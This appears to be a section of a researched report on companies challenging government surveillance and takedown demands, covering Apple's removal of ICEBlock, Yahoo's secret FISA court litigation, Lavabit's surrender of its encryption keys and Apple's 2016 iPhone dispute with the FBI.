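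This fits what we would expect from the worked example for a demand of moderate value. But the government has until 14 December to reply in writing, and the judge will hear arguments on 6 January 2027. Prosecutors may also have a stronger basis for some of the subpoenas than DHS had. One of the four plaintiffs posted "Burn ICE to the ground" after a shooting involving the agency. Investigators could call the post a threat, though the ACLU calls it protected speech.

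### Apple and ICEBlock

Unlike the librarians, Apple did not insist on legal process in October 2025. Joshua Aaron's app ICEBlock, released that April, let people anonymously report where they had seen ICE agents. After CNN covered it at the end of June, it reached the top of the App Store and officials began to attack it publicly. Aaron received death threats, and the Justice Department dismissed his wife, a forensic accountant who had worked there for more than a decade, according to a letter from Representative Jamie Raskin (2026) to Apple.

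On 24 September a gunman attacked an ICE facility in Dallas, and two detainees died. On 2 October Apple removed ICEBlock and similar apps. The same day, Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that her department had contacted Apple "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app" and that Apple had done so. In a statement carried by Reuters (2025), Apple attributed the decision to information from law enforcement about safety risks. In an email to Aaron, which Police1 quoted, the company said people could use the app to harm officers.

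No official had cited a law that required the removal. The safety concern may still have been sincere. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to Apple that the Dallas gunman had used ICEBlock to track agents, although the FBI's director had said only that the gunman had researched such apps. Google removed a similar app on the same day and said the Justice Department had not approached it, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Apple and Google remove ICE tracking and oversight apps after pressure* (2025). Apple might have reached the same decision without the call. Because Apple did not wait for an order, no court has considered whether the department could have obtained one.

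Apple avoided a quarrel with an administration that had threatened individual firms with tariffs, but Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, demanded an explanation in June 2026. Apple replied in July that it had removed the apps because of concerns about agents' safety, including some that the administration had raised. *Apple Faces Scrutiny for Removing Apps Alerting Users to ICE Operations* (Alvarado, 2026) reports that Raskin disputed this and asked for an independent review.

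The people whose apps were removed had to sue the officials themselves, as Aaron did in December 2025. The *Defendants' Reply in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2026), like earlier government filings, makes the standing argument from *Murthy* that Apple had its own reasons, so Aaron cannot trace the removal to Bondi. Aaron points to Bondi's public boast, evidence that the *Murthy* plaintiffs lacked. The judge had not ruled on the motion by mid-November 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*. Apple's insistence that it used its own judgement may protect its reputation, but it also helps the government's defence.

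A parallel suit went better. Mark Hodges, whose app Eyes Up stored videos of ICE operations, and Kae Rosado, who ran a Facebook group on sightings in Chicago, sued in February 2026. In April, Judge Jorge Alonso found that they were likely to win because officials had "demanded, rather than requested" that Apple and Facebook remove their work (MediaPost, *Judge Sides Against Trump Admin In Battle Over ICE Monitoring Tools*). In November, the government agreed to stop its efforts permanently. But the court could not order the two companies to restore anything, as the law professor Eric Goldman noted in *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (2026). Goldman thought the government had in effect already won, since it had sidelined both tools for months.

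### How often the government gave up

The table covers the challenges described above to national security letters and subpoenas. It leaves out ICEBlock, because Apple made no challenge.

| Demand | Who challenged it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| National security letter to Calyx (2004) | Merrill, its owner | FBI withdrew it in 2006 |
| National security letter to Library Connection (2005) | The recipient | FBI withdrew it in 2006 |
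| National security letter to the Internet Archive (2007) | The recipient | FBI withdrew it in 2008 |
| National security letter to Microsoft (2013) | The recipient | FBI withdrew it |
| 19 national security letters to Google (2013) | The recipient | Judge ordered compliance with 17 |
| National security letter to the Internet Archive (2016) | The recipient | FBI withdrew it in 2016 |
| DHS subpoena, Northern California (2025) | A user | DHS withdrew it |
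| DHS subpoena, Pennsylvania (2025) | A user | DHS withdrew it in January 2026 |
| DHS subpoena about StopICE.Net (2025) | The account's operators | On hold in October 2025 |
| Grand jury subpoenas (2026) | Four users | Hearing due in January 2027 |

Excluding the last two rows, the government dropped its demand in seven of eight challenges, but this does not mean that a firm has a seven-in-eight chance of success.

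The table includes only publicly known cases, and gag orders affect which cases become public. When the FBI withdraws a letter, it has less reason to keep the dispute secret, and a recipient who has won has good reason to publicise it. A firm that challenged a letter, lost and remains under a gag would not appear in the table. The challengers were also unusual, since most were librarians, privacy advocates or users with free help from civil liberties lawyers, who choose cases they expect to win. The table also misses some successes, such as when a company lawyer asks an agent for the legal basis of a request and never hears back.

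The number of unchallenged demands is very large. The Justice Department's inspector general counted 143,074 requests in national security letters from 2003 to 2005, although one letter can contain several requests. The table includes only two challenges from those years, brought by Merrill and Library Connection.

Withdrawing a demand can also serve the government's interests, because it usually ends the case before a court can set a precedent. The agency gives up one set of records but keeps the power to demand others. The FBI likewise dropped its 2016 case against Apple before the main hearing. Merrill and the Connecticut librarians got further because they kept fighting the gag, so the courts still had a dispute to decide.

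## What did Yahoo gain by fighting surveillance directives in a secret court?

When someone challenged a national security letter, the FBI often withdrew it before a court could set a precedent. In Yahoo's case, the government went to court itself and won. The dispute lasted from November 2007 to August 2008 and was heard only by the FISA court and its appeals court, the FISA Court of Review. The public did not learn of Yahoo's involvement until 2013.

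### Why Yahoo refused

The 1978 surveillance statute required the government to show a FISA court judge that each target was probably a foreign power or its agent. The Protect America Act, which Congress passed in August 2007, removed that step for targets "reasonably believed" to be outside the United States, even if they were Americans. The attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, could authorise surveillance for up to a year and issue directives requiring companies to help immediately.

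Yahoo had received a directive, which was a legal order, whereas Qwest had turned down an informal request. But under the act, a company that objected to a directive could petition the FISA court, or it could refuse to comply and leave the attorney general to ask the court to compel it.

The government served its directives on 8 November 2007. Yahoo's outside lawyer, Marc Zwillinger, replied the same day that the company would not help "absent a Court Order compelling such assistance". His letter is attached to the *Declaration of Matthew G. Olsen*, a Justice Department official's account of the dispute, which the government released in 2014.

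Zwillinger's main objection rested on the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and usually requires a warrant. The surveillance could collect the communications of Americans living abroad and of Americans at home who wrote to someone abroad. He also argued that the FISA court's review was too weak and would come after the surveillance had begun, and that gathering foreign intelligence only had to be "a significant purpose" of the surveillance.

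Zwillinger's last point concerned Yahoo's own liability. The act protected companies that obeyed directives, but it was due to lapse in February 2008, while a directive could last a year. A FISA court order carried its own immunity. He mentioned the ongoing lawsuits against the telephone carriers. So Yahoo had the same practical reason to want an order as any other firm worried about being sued.

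Yahoo and the government then discussed which of them should go to court. According to Yahoo's appeal brief, which also came out in 2014, a petition from Yahoo would have triggered short statutory deadlines, and both sides wanted more time for the constitutional questions. On 21 November the government asked the FISA court to compel Yahoo to comply.

### The order and the threatened fine

The FISA court took written arguments for five months and held no hearing. On 25 April 2008 Judge Reggie Walton ruled for the government in a 98-page opinion and ordered Yahoo to comply "forthwith". He attached some conditions, including that the attorney general reauthorise surveillance every 90 days if the target was likely to be an American.

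Yahoo's lawyers had trouble reading the opinion. On 29 April Zwillinger could inspect a redacted copy at the Justice Department, but he could not take notes on page 70, which dealt with the kinds of help Yahoo had to give. He received his own copy on the morning of 5 May, together with a letter demanding to know by six that evening whether Yahoo would comply. Yahoo filed its appeal that day. On 6 May it asked the court to suspend the order during the appeal, and told the government that it would not begin surveillance until the court answered.

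The Justice Department responded on 9 May with its *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt*. It asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, if the court refused the suspension and Yahoo had not begun to comply within 24 hours. At the minimum rate, the fine would have totalled $1.75 million after one week and $1.75 million × (2ⁿ − 1) after *n* weeks.

| Length of refusal | Total fine |
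|---|---|
| 4 weeks | $26 million |
| 8 weeks | $446 million |
| 12 weeks | $7.2 billion |
| From 12 May until the appeal ruling on 22 August | About $45 billion |

Yahoo's 2008 revenue was $7.2 billion, according to a Washington Post report carried by the New Zealand Herald. Federal law would have required Yahoo to tell its shareholders about fines on this scale, though the court had classified the case.

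On 9 May the court refused to suspend the order. Yahoo began surveillance of the government's priority accounts on 12 May, 17 days after the order was issued, and so avoided the fine. The judge had also been under pressure. ZwillGen's *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014), written by Yahoo's lawyers, quotes a sworn statement by the Director of National Intelligence that a suspension "could cause great harm to the United States". Yahoo did not see that statement until the records were declassified.

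The Justice Department later defended its motion by pointing out, fairly, that it had sought penalties only after Yahoo lost in court and then refused to obey. A firm that keeps refusing after a judge has ruled is no longer waiting for a formal order, and courts often require compliance during an appeal. Zwillinger argued at the time that a company that promptly asks the court to suspend an order is not in contempt while it waits for the answer. Either way, the penalties made it impractical for Yahoo to keep refusing until a higher court had decided whether the order was lawful.

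### Why the appeals court upheld the directives

Three judges of the Court of Review heard the appeal on 19 June 2008 in Providence, Rhode Island. By then Yahoo had received lists of accounts to put under surveillance, and Zwillinger brought redacted copies with him. Some of the accounts did not exist, and he argued that the government might be using bad information. He said its mistakes would probably fall on Americans, because Yahoo had more users in the United States than in any other country. Chief Judge Bruce Selya suggested that the targets might have closed their accounts to stay ahead of the government, according to *A Quick Summary of Oral Argument in In Re Directives* (Ely, 2014).

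In a transcript that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review (2014) later unsealed, Judge Morris Arnold asked Yahoo, "If this order is enforced and it's secret, how can you be hurt?" Zwillinger answered that Yahoo was being forced to take part in surveillance it believed was unconstitutional. Secrecy can weaken a company's case in this way because customers who don't know about the surveillance can't leave over it.

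The court ruled against Yahoo on 22 August but held that the company had standing to challenge the directives. The government had argued that Yahoo could not rely on its customers' Fourth Amendment rights. Selya (2008), in *In re Directives*, rejected this because the Protect America Act let a company challenge "the legality" of a directive without limiting the grounds. He also found that having to carry out the surveillance injured Yahoo.

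Selya then considered whether the government needed warrants. The Supreme Court had never recognised an exception for foreign intelligence, and had left the question open in 1972. But it had allowed some searches without a warrant, such as drug tests for school athletes and railway workers, when the purpose went beyond ordinary law enforcement and a warrant requirement would get in the way. Selya found that both conditions applied, because the surveillance was meant to protect national security and waiting for warrants would probably delay the collection of urgent information. He therefore recognised an exception for foreign intelligence surveillance of foreign powers and their agents, if the government reasonably believed they were outside the United States.

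Yahoo argued that any such exception should cover only surveillance whose *primary* purpose was foreign intelligence. The same court had already accepted "a significant purpose" as sufficient in 2002, and Selya saw no reason to change that.

Even without a warrant, a search has to be reasonable. To decide this, Selya weighed the government's interest, which he put at the highest level, against the protections for people's privacy. He listed five:

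- procedures for checking that targets were abroad
- rules limiting what the government could keep and share about Americans
- a procedure to ensure that foreign intelligence was a significant purpose
- a finding by the attorney general of probable cause that an American target was a foreign agent
- a further set of procedures that remain redacted in the published opinion

The government itself had added the attorney general's finding and the redacted procedures, which were not in the Protect America Act. Selya upheld the act only as the government was applying it to Yahoo, and cautioned that he was not endorsing "broad-based, indiscriminate executive power".

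The ruling's weak point is its treatment of evidence. Selya faulted Yahoo for offering no proof of actual harm or of a serious risk of error, but Yahoo had not seen the procedures it was supposed to find errors in, or an earlier FISA court decision about them. Senator Russ Feingold objected in 2009, in a statement quoted on emptywheel, that the ruling left the company to identify problems using information it did not have. Selya also accepted the government's assurance, which Yahoo had no way to check, that it kept no database of information collected incidentally about Americans. emptywheel's *Yahoo's Lawyer's Take on the Yahoo Trove* disputes the government's account to the court of how it used this material, and argues that officials were searching it.

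Yahoo did not take the case to the Supreme Court.

### How long the case stayed secret

The table gives the delays to the nearest month.

| Date | What became public | Time since the directives | Time since the appeal ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2009 | A redacted version of the appeal ruling, without Yahoo's name | 1 year 2 months | 5 months |
| 28 June 2013 | Yahoo's identity, by court order | 5 years 8 months | 4 years 10 months |
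| 11 September 2014 | About 1,500 pages of court records | 6 years 10 months | 6 years 1 month |
| 13 November 2014 | The transcript of the oral argument | 7 years | 6 years 3 months |
| 27 April 2016 | Further records from the FISA court | 8 years 6 months | 7 years 8 months |

The Court of Review published the redacted ruling in 2009 because it thought publication would serve the public interest. Lawyers could read most of the constitutional argument, which is more than an informal arrangement would have given them. But they could not tell which company had brought the case or what the government had demanded from it. Stephen Vladeck, a law professor, later said that they knew the decision was important but "could only guess at why".

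Yahoo's name became public because of a leak. In June 2013 newspapers used Snowden's documents to reveal PRISM, the programme through which the NSA obtained emails and other data from Yahoo and other large internet companies. About a week later the New York Times identified Yahoo as the company in the 2008 case, in a report the Bend Bulletin also ran as *Secret 2008 ruling puts tech companies in a bind* (2013). Yahoo asked both courts to release more about the case, and the government did not object. On 28 June the Court of Review lifted the seal on Yahoo's name and ordered a new review of what had to stay classified, noting that "recent events" might have changed the government's view.

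The records were released another 15 months after Yahoo's name became public, and the remaining FISA court papers were not released until 2016. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B* describes repeated motions by Yahoo, a stay of about a year, and a dispute over whether officials had reviewed the original documents or only redacted copies.

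Without the leak, the wait would probably have been much longer. The contempt motion was marked for declassification on 8 May 2033, and ZwillGen says the government originally told Yahoo's lawyers that they would have to stay silent for 25 years. It therefore seems unlikely that Yahoo was fighting for publicity, and Elizabeth Banker, the company lawyer who managed the case, wrote that Yahoo had not expected publicity.

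Secrecy also kept the case out of the debate in Congress. The FISA Amendments Act, which replaced the Protect America Act, became law on 10 July 2008, three weeks after the oral argument and six weeks before the ruling. Voters could not have known that a large internet company was challenging the earlier act as unconstitutional. The formal process created a record, but a gag and classification kept it from the public until someone broke the law.

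### Did losing make things worse?

Yahoo's challenge left the government in a stronger position, in one respect, than quiet compliance would have. Timberg (2014) reported in the Washington Post article *U.S. threatened massive fine to force Yahoo to release data* that the ruling helped officials convince other companies that the courts had tested their demands and found them constitutional. Google, Facebook, Apple and AOL eventually complied. With the court's permission, officials showed the companies documents from the Yahoo case, according to the ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. The government could use the ruling in private negotiations, but secrecy prevented Yahoo from telling its customers or the public that it had objected.

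It is uncertain how much difference the ruling made. Microsoft had joined PRISM before it, so at least one large company did not need a precedent to join. The others would have faced the same kind of directives and a court that rejected only two of 8,591 surveillance applications between 2008 and 2012. The ruling probably saved the government some arguments and discouraged companies that might have sued, but it is less likely that several of them would have held out for long without the ruling.

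Yahoo did win on standing. If the court had accepted the government's argument that Yahoo lacked standing, hardly anyone could have challenged this kind of surveillance until prosecutors used the results against a defendant. According to ZwillGen, Congress wrote companies' right to challenge directives into the 2008 act. The government later changed its position and argued, in a case brought by people who feared surveillance, that only the companies had standing.

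The new act also required the FISA court to decide whether an American abroad was a foreign agent before the government could target them, a decision that the attorney general had previously made alone. In a summary published with the court records, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2014) called the act "even more protective" than the law the court had upheld. The court requirement was close to what Yahoo had asked for on behalf of Americans abroad. But nothing in the released records shows that Yahoo's case led Congress to add it, and Congress was already rewriting the law when the case was argued.

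The records became more useful once they were public. After the PRISM leaks, critics accused Yahoo of willingly helping the NSA, and Yahoo told the FISA court in July 2013 that disclosure would let it show that it had "objected strenuously". The letters and briefs proved this as a press statement could not have. They also showed how one-sided the proceedings had been. In 2015 Congress provided for outside advocates who can argue against the government in the FISA court, and Yahoo said in 2016 that its documents showed why such reforms mattered. The Snowden leaks had already created pressure for reform, so the Yahoo records at most added to it.

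For the first five years, the case helped the government more than it helped Yahoo's users. It gave officials a precedent and delayed the surveillance by only about six months. Most of the later benefit depended on a leak that Yahoo could not have planned or lawfully caused.

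## What happened when Lavabit refused to hand over its encryption keys?

Lavabit shut down within six weeks of the start of its legal fight, so its customers knew something was wrong much sooner than Yahoo's, who learned of that company's fight five years after it began. Lavabit was an email provider in Dallas that marketed its privacy, and Ladar Levison was its sole owner. It had more than 400,000 users, about 100,000 of whom paid, according to Harvard CRCS's *An Open Conversation about Internet Communications Privacy*. In June 2013 the FBI was investigating one of them. The courts kept the customer's name sealed, but he was Edward Snowden, who had just begun leaking the NSA's documents.

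### Why one set of keys exposed every customer

Lavabit encrypted its paying customers' stored email so that, in theory, only someone with the customer's password could read it. It also encrypted the connection between each customer's computer and its servers, using a standard method called SSL.

*In re Under Seal* (Agee, 2014), the appeals court opinion that ended the case, compares SSL to a self-locking padlock. Anyone can snap it shut, as a customer's computer does with the company's public key, but only the company can open it, using a private key that it keeps secret.

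Lavabit had five pairs of keys, one for each email protocol it supported, and all customers using a protocol shared the same pair. Anyone who obtained the private keys could therefore read any customer's traffic and impersonate Lavabit's servers. They could also capture customers' passwords, which travelled over the same connections, and use them to unlock stored mail. The FBI could not ask for a key to Snowden's connection alone because none existed. Lavabit's *Brief of Appellant* (2013) likened the demand to making a hotel surrender a master key to all its rooms.

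### From the first order to the closure

Levison did comply with a grand jury subpoena that the FBI served in early June for the customer's billing and subscriber details. Lavabit's privacy policy said the company would disclose information about an individual user if the law compelled it to.

On 28 June a magistrate judge authorised the FBI to attach a monitoring device, called a pen/trap device, to Lavabit's system for 60 days. The device could record metadata, such as the senders, recipients and times of the target's emails, but not their contents. Such an order is easier to get than a warrant for the contents. This order also required Lavabit to give the FBI any technical assistance it needed to install and use the device. When agents visited Levison that day, he told them that Lavabit did not want to "defeat [its] own system". The judge then ordered Lavabit to provide the data unencrypted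 and warned that refusal could be criminal contempt.

For the next eleven days, Levison ignored the FBI's requests to talk. On 9 July Claude Hilton, a federal district judge in Virginia, ordered him to come to court and explain himself. Two days later prosecutors issued a grand jury subpoena that explicitly demanded the keys. Agents came to deliver it and knocked on his door, then saw him leave by the back of the building and drive away. They served him that evening.

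On 13 July Levison emailed prosecutors a compromise in which Lavabit would record the target's metadata itself and keep its keys. He wanted $2,000 for the work and would deliver the data at the end of the 60 days, or at intervals if his schedule allowed. Daily delivery would cost another $1,500. Prosecutors turned him down the same day, mainly because they wanted the data in real time. Agee pointed out that they would also have had no way to check its accuracy.

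Hilton issued a search warrant for the keys on 16 July, with a gag order. Levison appeared before him that day without a lawyer. He agreed to let the FBI install its device but objected to surrendering the keys, because that would compromise all the secure traffic on his network. The FBI installed the device, but it could not pick out the target's data from the encrypted stream. Lavabit, which by then had a lawyer again, asked Hilton to set aside the warrant and the subpoena. Hilton refused on 1 August and gave the company until five o'clock the next afternoon to produce the keys.

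Levison met the deadline with an 11-page printout of the keys in 4-point type. The FBI would have had to type in 2,560 characters by hand, according to WAMC's *How Snowden's Email Provider Tried To Foil The FBI Using Tiny Font* (2013). Prosecutors called the printout largely illegible and asked for an electronic copy by the morning of Monday 5 August. Levison did not provide one, and that day Hilton fined him and Lavabit $5,000 a day until they complied.

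On 7 August, after at most three days of fines, Levison left a disk containing the keys at the FBI's Dallas office. He then shut Lavabit down, on the same day according to the government and on 8 August according to press reports.

The government had lost about six weeks of data on its target. The order still had 20 days to run, but after the closure there was no more traffic to record. Lavabit's lawyers noted that the FBI could still use the keys on any traffic it had already intercepted.

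### Who was being unreasonable?

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief of the United States* (2013) describes an owner who avoided agents and took 15 days to suggest an alternative. On 1 August, 34 days after the first order, his lawyer said that work on the alternative had not begun and would take a week to a week and a half. Prosecutors wrote that marketing a service as secure "does not give one license to ignore a District Court". They had promised that software would discard other customers' data before any person saw it. They had also agreed that Lavabit could replace its keys when the surveillance ended, which they estimated would cost about $100. Lavabit's own motion had suggested replacing the keys if it lost.

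Levison gave a different account in Democracy Now!'s *Lavabit Founder*, a May 2014 interview. He said that agents demanded the keys at the first meeting, and that prosecutors rejected every compromise that would have used technical means to limit them to the data the court had authorised. He believed they wanted to capture passwords, and as evidence he cited newly unsealed papers in which they also sought users' own encryption keys and Lavabit's source code. His lawyers added that the gag order would have forced him to mislead customers who were paying for security.

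The two sides also disagreed about how much the FBI needed the keys. Levison said a prosecutor had admitted at the appeal hearing that the FBI needed them only to get the target's login and logout times. The Justice Department's brief had said that the device was also missing data about some of the target's emails.

The government has the stronger argument about Levison's conduct in July. It said in its brief that agents are usually happy to let a provider collect the data with its own equipment. If he had offered daily delivery on 28 June, prosecutors would have found it harder to justify requesting the keys, and a judge might have been less willing to order their surrender. His 13 July offer came late, and under its basic terms the FBI might have received no data until the end of August.

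Levison was right about the risk, though. Only the law limited what the FBI could look at, and Lavabit couldn't check whether agents kept their promise. When the case became public that October, the company that had certified Lavabit's keys revoked them, which industry rules require once someone else has a private key. Replacing the keys after the surveillance would have protected customers from then on, but not while the FBI was using the old ones.

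### Why the appeals court left the main question open

Lavabit appealed against the contempt order. On 16 April 2014 three judges of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, unanimously upheld it. They did not decide whether the government can make an email provider surrender its private keys.

Lavabit's main argument on appeal was that the law behind the order of 28 June did not require it to hand over its keys. The section on pen registers, which record outgoing messages, requires a provider to help with the "installation" of the device. Lavabit argued that keys had nothing to do with installation, since the FBI had installed its device without them. It added that Congress would not have granted so drastic a power in a vague clause about technical help. The government replied that the section on trap-and-trace devices, which record incoming messages, covers "installation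 and operation". It also cited 1994 congressional reports that assumed a company must decrypt messages if it supplied the encryption and can undo it.

The judges did not rule on this argument because Lavabit had never raised it before Hilton. Appeals courts normally consider only points raised in the trial court, so that the trial judge has a chance to correct mistakes and the other side has a chance to produce evidence. There are narrow exceptions for serious and obvious errors, but Lavabit had not argued that its case met them.

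| Demand for the keys | Did Lavabit challenge it before Hilton? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pen/trap order of 28 June | Only in one sentence that Levison spoke at the July hearing | The appeals court held that the argument was forfeited |
| Grand jury subpoena of 11 July | Yes | The government withdrew it |
| Search warrant of 16 July | Yes | The appeals court did not rule on it |

Hilton had based his order of 1 August on both the warrant and the pen/trap order, so Lavabit had to defeat both. Once the judges found that it could no longer contest the pen/trap order, they didn't need to consider the warrant. They also left Lavabit's constitutional arguments undecided, including its claim that a warrant can't reach keys that are neither evidence of a crime nor its proceeds. The law professor Orin Kerr had predicted that Lavabit would have a hard time because it had to beat every order, according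 to *Lavabit Challenges Contempt Order in the Fourth Circuit* (Dissent, 2013).

Levison said this was unfair because he had been given too little time to find a lawyer for the July hearing, and Hilton had imposed the fine before his lawyer could object. Agee replied that Lavabit had a lawyer when it filed its motion in late July, but the motion did not mention the pen/trap order. At the hearing on 1 August, the lawyer conceded that the government was entitled to the information. Agee was also unpersuaded by the argument that the case was of great public concern, which he saw as a reason not to decide it on an incomplete record.

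The ruling therefore leaves largely open whether other companies must hand over their keys. EFF, which supported Lavabit's appeal, says the court did not settle whether or how the government can compel a provider to do so. The government raised a similar possibility in 2016, suggesting in a footnote that Apple might prefer to surrender its source code and signing key, according to CIO's *Government hints it may demand iOS source code, signing key*.

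### Closing the company as a signal

The gag order barred Levison from discussing the warrant, but it did not require him to stay in business. He wrote on Lavabit's website that he had to choose whether "to become complicit in crimes against the American people" or abandon nearly ten years of work. He advised readers not to trust their private data to any company with physical ties to the United States.

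In *Give Me Complicity or Give Me Death*, written on the day of the closure, Granick (2013) inferred from the notice that Lavabit had received a demand for user information about six weeks earlier, along with a gag order that hid even the demand's existence. But the notice did not mention that the government wanted the keys, the fact that mattered most to customers. They learned it from court papers unsealed in early October, eight weeks after the closure. In an interview around that time, WNYC's *Lavabit Founder Talks about Snowden While Under a Gag Order* (2013), Levison said that if he had a case pending, "I have to pretend it doesn't exist". Hilton lifted the last of the gag orders on 13 June 2016, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Lavabit*.

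Closing also carried a legal risk. On the day Lavabit shut, a prosecutor emailed Levison's lawyer saying Levison might have "violated the court order", according to Techdirt's *Feds Threaten To Arrest Lavabit Founder For Shutting Down His Service* (2013). The government later complained that the closure had alerted the target. But the fine Levison appealed was for withholding the keys, and Hilton had imposed it before the closure. No court ruled on whether a company under a gag order may shut down in protest.

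Levison lost his business when Lavabit closed, and his customers lost their accounts without warning, including about 50 million stored messages. Lavabit reopened to its old customers almost three and a half years later, on 20 January 2017, as The Intercept's *Encrypted Email Service Once Used by Edward Snowden to Relaunch* (2017) reported, but they still could not read their old mail. Lavabit now kept its key in a tamper-resistant device from which its own staff could not extract it, so it could no longer hand the key over. Snowden told The Intercept that the closure had earned Lavabit a reputation for "a proven willingness to shut down the company rather than sell out their users".

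Closing Lavabit protected customers from further surveillance better than the appeal did. It was a crude way to inform the public, since a company can close only once and closing does not explain what the government asked for. Few companies could do it. Schneier on Security's *Lavabit E-Mail Service Shut Down* contrasts Levison, who could close Lavabit on his own, with a public corporation owned by shareholders. Silent Circle, which also sold encrypted communications, closed its email service around the same time but kept its other products. It said that it had received no government demands and was acting before any came. Other firms have used less drastic signals, such as warrant canaries or, in Apple's case in Britain, the withdrawal of a single feature.

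### What Levison could have done differently

Lavabit should have had a lawyer handle its first reply. On 28 June the agents could not tell whether Levison was refusing because the task was impossible, too difficult or against Lavabit's business. Yahoo's lawyer had put his objections in writing on the day the directives arrived. Yahoo also lost, but it got a ruling on those objections. Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit* drew the lesson "get good legal counsel immediately".

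The lawyer then has to challenge every order on every available ground before the first judge, because an appeals court can uphold a penalty based on any order the company did not challenge. These grounds include the wording of a statute as well as the Constitution. If the judge relies on an order that the company thought was no longer in dispute, the company should object again in writing. If the company offers an alternative, it should do so immediately and on terms that give the government what the order requires.

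The printout was a mistake because Levison could have refused. Under US law, a company that is not itself under investigation usually has to disobey an order for evidence and be found in contempt before it can appeal. Lavabit's own lawyers called this a "long-recognized option". If Levison had told Hilton on 2 August that he would not produce the keys, and why, he would probably have faced the same fine and had the same right to appeal. He could also have asked for the order to be suspended in the meantime, as Yahoo did, but Agee's detailed chronology includes no such request.

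Instead he appeared to comply by handing over an unusable printout of the keys, which gained him five days. *Fourth Circuit Decision in Lavabit* (Rosenzweig, 2014) described this as complying "in an obstructive manner", and Agee wrote that Lavabit "dallied". Lavabit would have lost the appeal even without the printout, because it had forfeited its argument. But the printout made it easy for prosecutors to portray a serious objection, about the privacy of 400,000 people, as a prank.

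## What did Apple's refusal to unlock an iPhone in 2016 achieve?

Levison could not tell his customers why he was closing Lavabit, but when Apple fought the FBI less than three years later, the court order was public on the day a judge signed it. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, answered it in an open letter.

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tafsheen Malik, attacked the Inland Regional Center in San Bernardino, California, killing 14 people and wounding 22. Police killed the couple later that day. The next day the FBI seized Farook's work phone, an iPhone 5C, under a search warrant. His employer, the county's public health department, owned the phone and agreed to the search, but Farook had locked it with a passcode that nobody else knew.

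### What the FBI asked Apple to build

An iPhone decrypts its files using both the user's passcode and a secret number that Apple fuses into each phone during manufacture. The FBI therefore had to guess the passcode on the phone itself, and Apple's operating system, iOS, made that hard in three ways. It could erase the decryption keys after ten wrong guesses. It imposed delays that rose from one minute after the fifth wrong guess to an hour after the ninth. It also required someone to type each guess on the screen.

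The Justice Department's *Government's Ex Parte Application for Order Compelling Apple Inc. to Assist Agents* (2016) asked for a special version of iOS without these obstacles. The FBI could not write it alone, because iPhones run only software that carries Apple's cryptographic signature. The software would load into temporary memory and leave Farook's data untouched. It would check the phone's unique identifier, so it would run on no other device. Apple could keep the phone and the software on its own premises while the FBI sent in guesses remotely.

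Only the phone's hardware would then slow the guessing, to about 80 milliseconds per attempt according to Apple's security guide. Trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take about 13 minutes, and trying all six-digit codes would take about 22 hours.

The FBI already had much of Farook's data, including iCloud backups, but the latest backup was from 19 October, six weeks before the attack. The county had reset the iCloud password at the FBI's request, which prevented the phone from making a new backup. Apple's lawyers wrote that the litigation "may not have been necessary" if the FBI had consulted Apple first (quoted in emptywheel, 2016).

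Apple had given the FBI the data it held and lent engineers to advise on other methods, but it would not voluntarily write the new software. On 16 February 2016 prosecutors applied to Sheri Pym, a federal magistrate judge, for an order, and she signed it that day without hearing from Apple.

### Who made the case public?

Apple may have wanted the dispute to stay secret. Six Colors' *Tim Cook's stand and the FBI's grandstanding* (2016) cites a New York Times report that Apple had asked the FBI to file the application under seal and that the government made it public instead. In an article reposted as MacSurfer's *Why Apple went to war with the FBI*, two people said that Apple had made the request to Justice Department officials in Washington, who replied that the decision belonged to the prosecutors in Los Angeles. Apple did not repeat the request to those prosecutors. One person close to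 the company said it had hoped to settle the matter in court without exposing its executives to a public fight.

All of these sources were anonymous, the two reports may rely on the same people, and neither Apple nor the department commented on the record. Apple's request for secrecy is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

There is much better evidence that the government chose to make the dispute public. Apple said in a filing, quoted in PhoneArena's *Three days after San Bernardino attack Apple delivered parcels of information*, that prosecutors released the application and order to the public at about the same time as they notified Apple. NDTV reported that officials knew the order would become public and hoped it would win them support. A former federal prosecutor said they had picked the case "to increase the chances of getting public opinion on their side". On 19 February the Justice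 Department filed a further motion to make Apple comply, although Apple had already said it would challenge the order and the court had set a timetable. The department conceded in a footnote that the motion was "not legally necessary".

Apple's refusal made the government seek an order, but the government chose to make it public, so Apple should not be credited with forcing a secret demand into the open. Officials in the worked example lost 3 from publicity, whereas these prosecutors expected to gain from it. If publicity had been worth 3 to them, a public order for the demand worth 10 would have been worth 6 − 4 + 3 = 5, and they would have had no reason to drop the demand. The case was about as sympathetic as prosecutors could hope for, because the phone's user was a dead terrorist and his employer, which owned the phone, wanted it searched. With a less popular demand, they might have preferred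 to file under seal.

Once the order was public, Apple used it to make its case publicly. In *A Message to Our Customers* (2016), Apple said that the moment called "for public discussion" and opposed the order as a threat to customers' security. In its motion to vacate the order, whose introduction appears in BrokeAndBroker's *READ FULL-TEXT Apple Inc Motion To Vacate* (2016), Apple accused the government of going "behind closed courtroom doors" to cut off debate. The complaint was fair in that Apple never got a hearing, but it is hard to reconcile with Apple's reported request for a seal.

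### What the All Writs Act allows

No statute specifically required Apple to write software for the FBI, so prosecutors relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to their work and "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order under the act requiring a telephone company to help the FBI install a device that recorded dialled numbers. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter under investigation, how much of a burden the order imposed, and whether the company's help was necessary.

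| Factor | The government's argument | Apple's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Apple made the phone, owns its software and designed the features that blocked the search | Apple sold the phone, took no part in the crime and does not hold the data |
| Burden | Apple writes code for a living, the government would reimburse it, and the software would run on one phone | The work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, and similar demands would follow |
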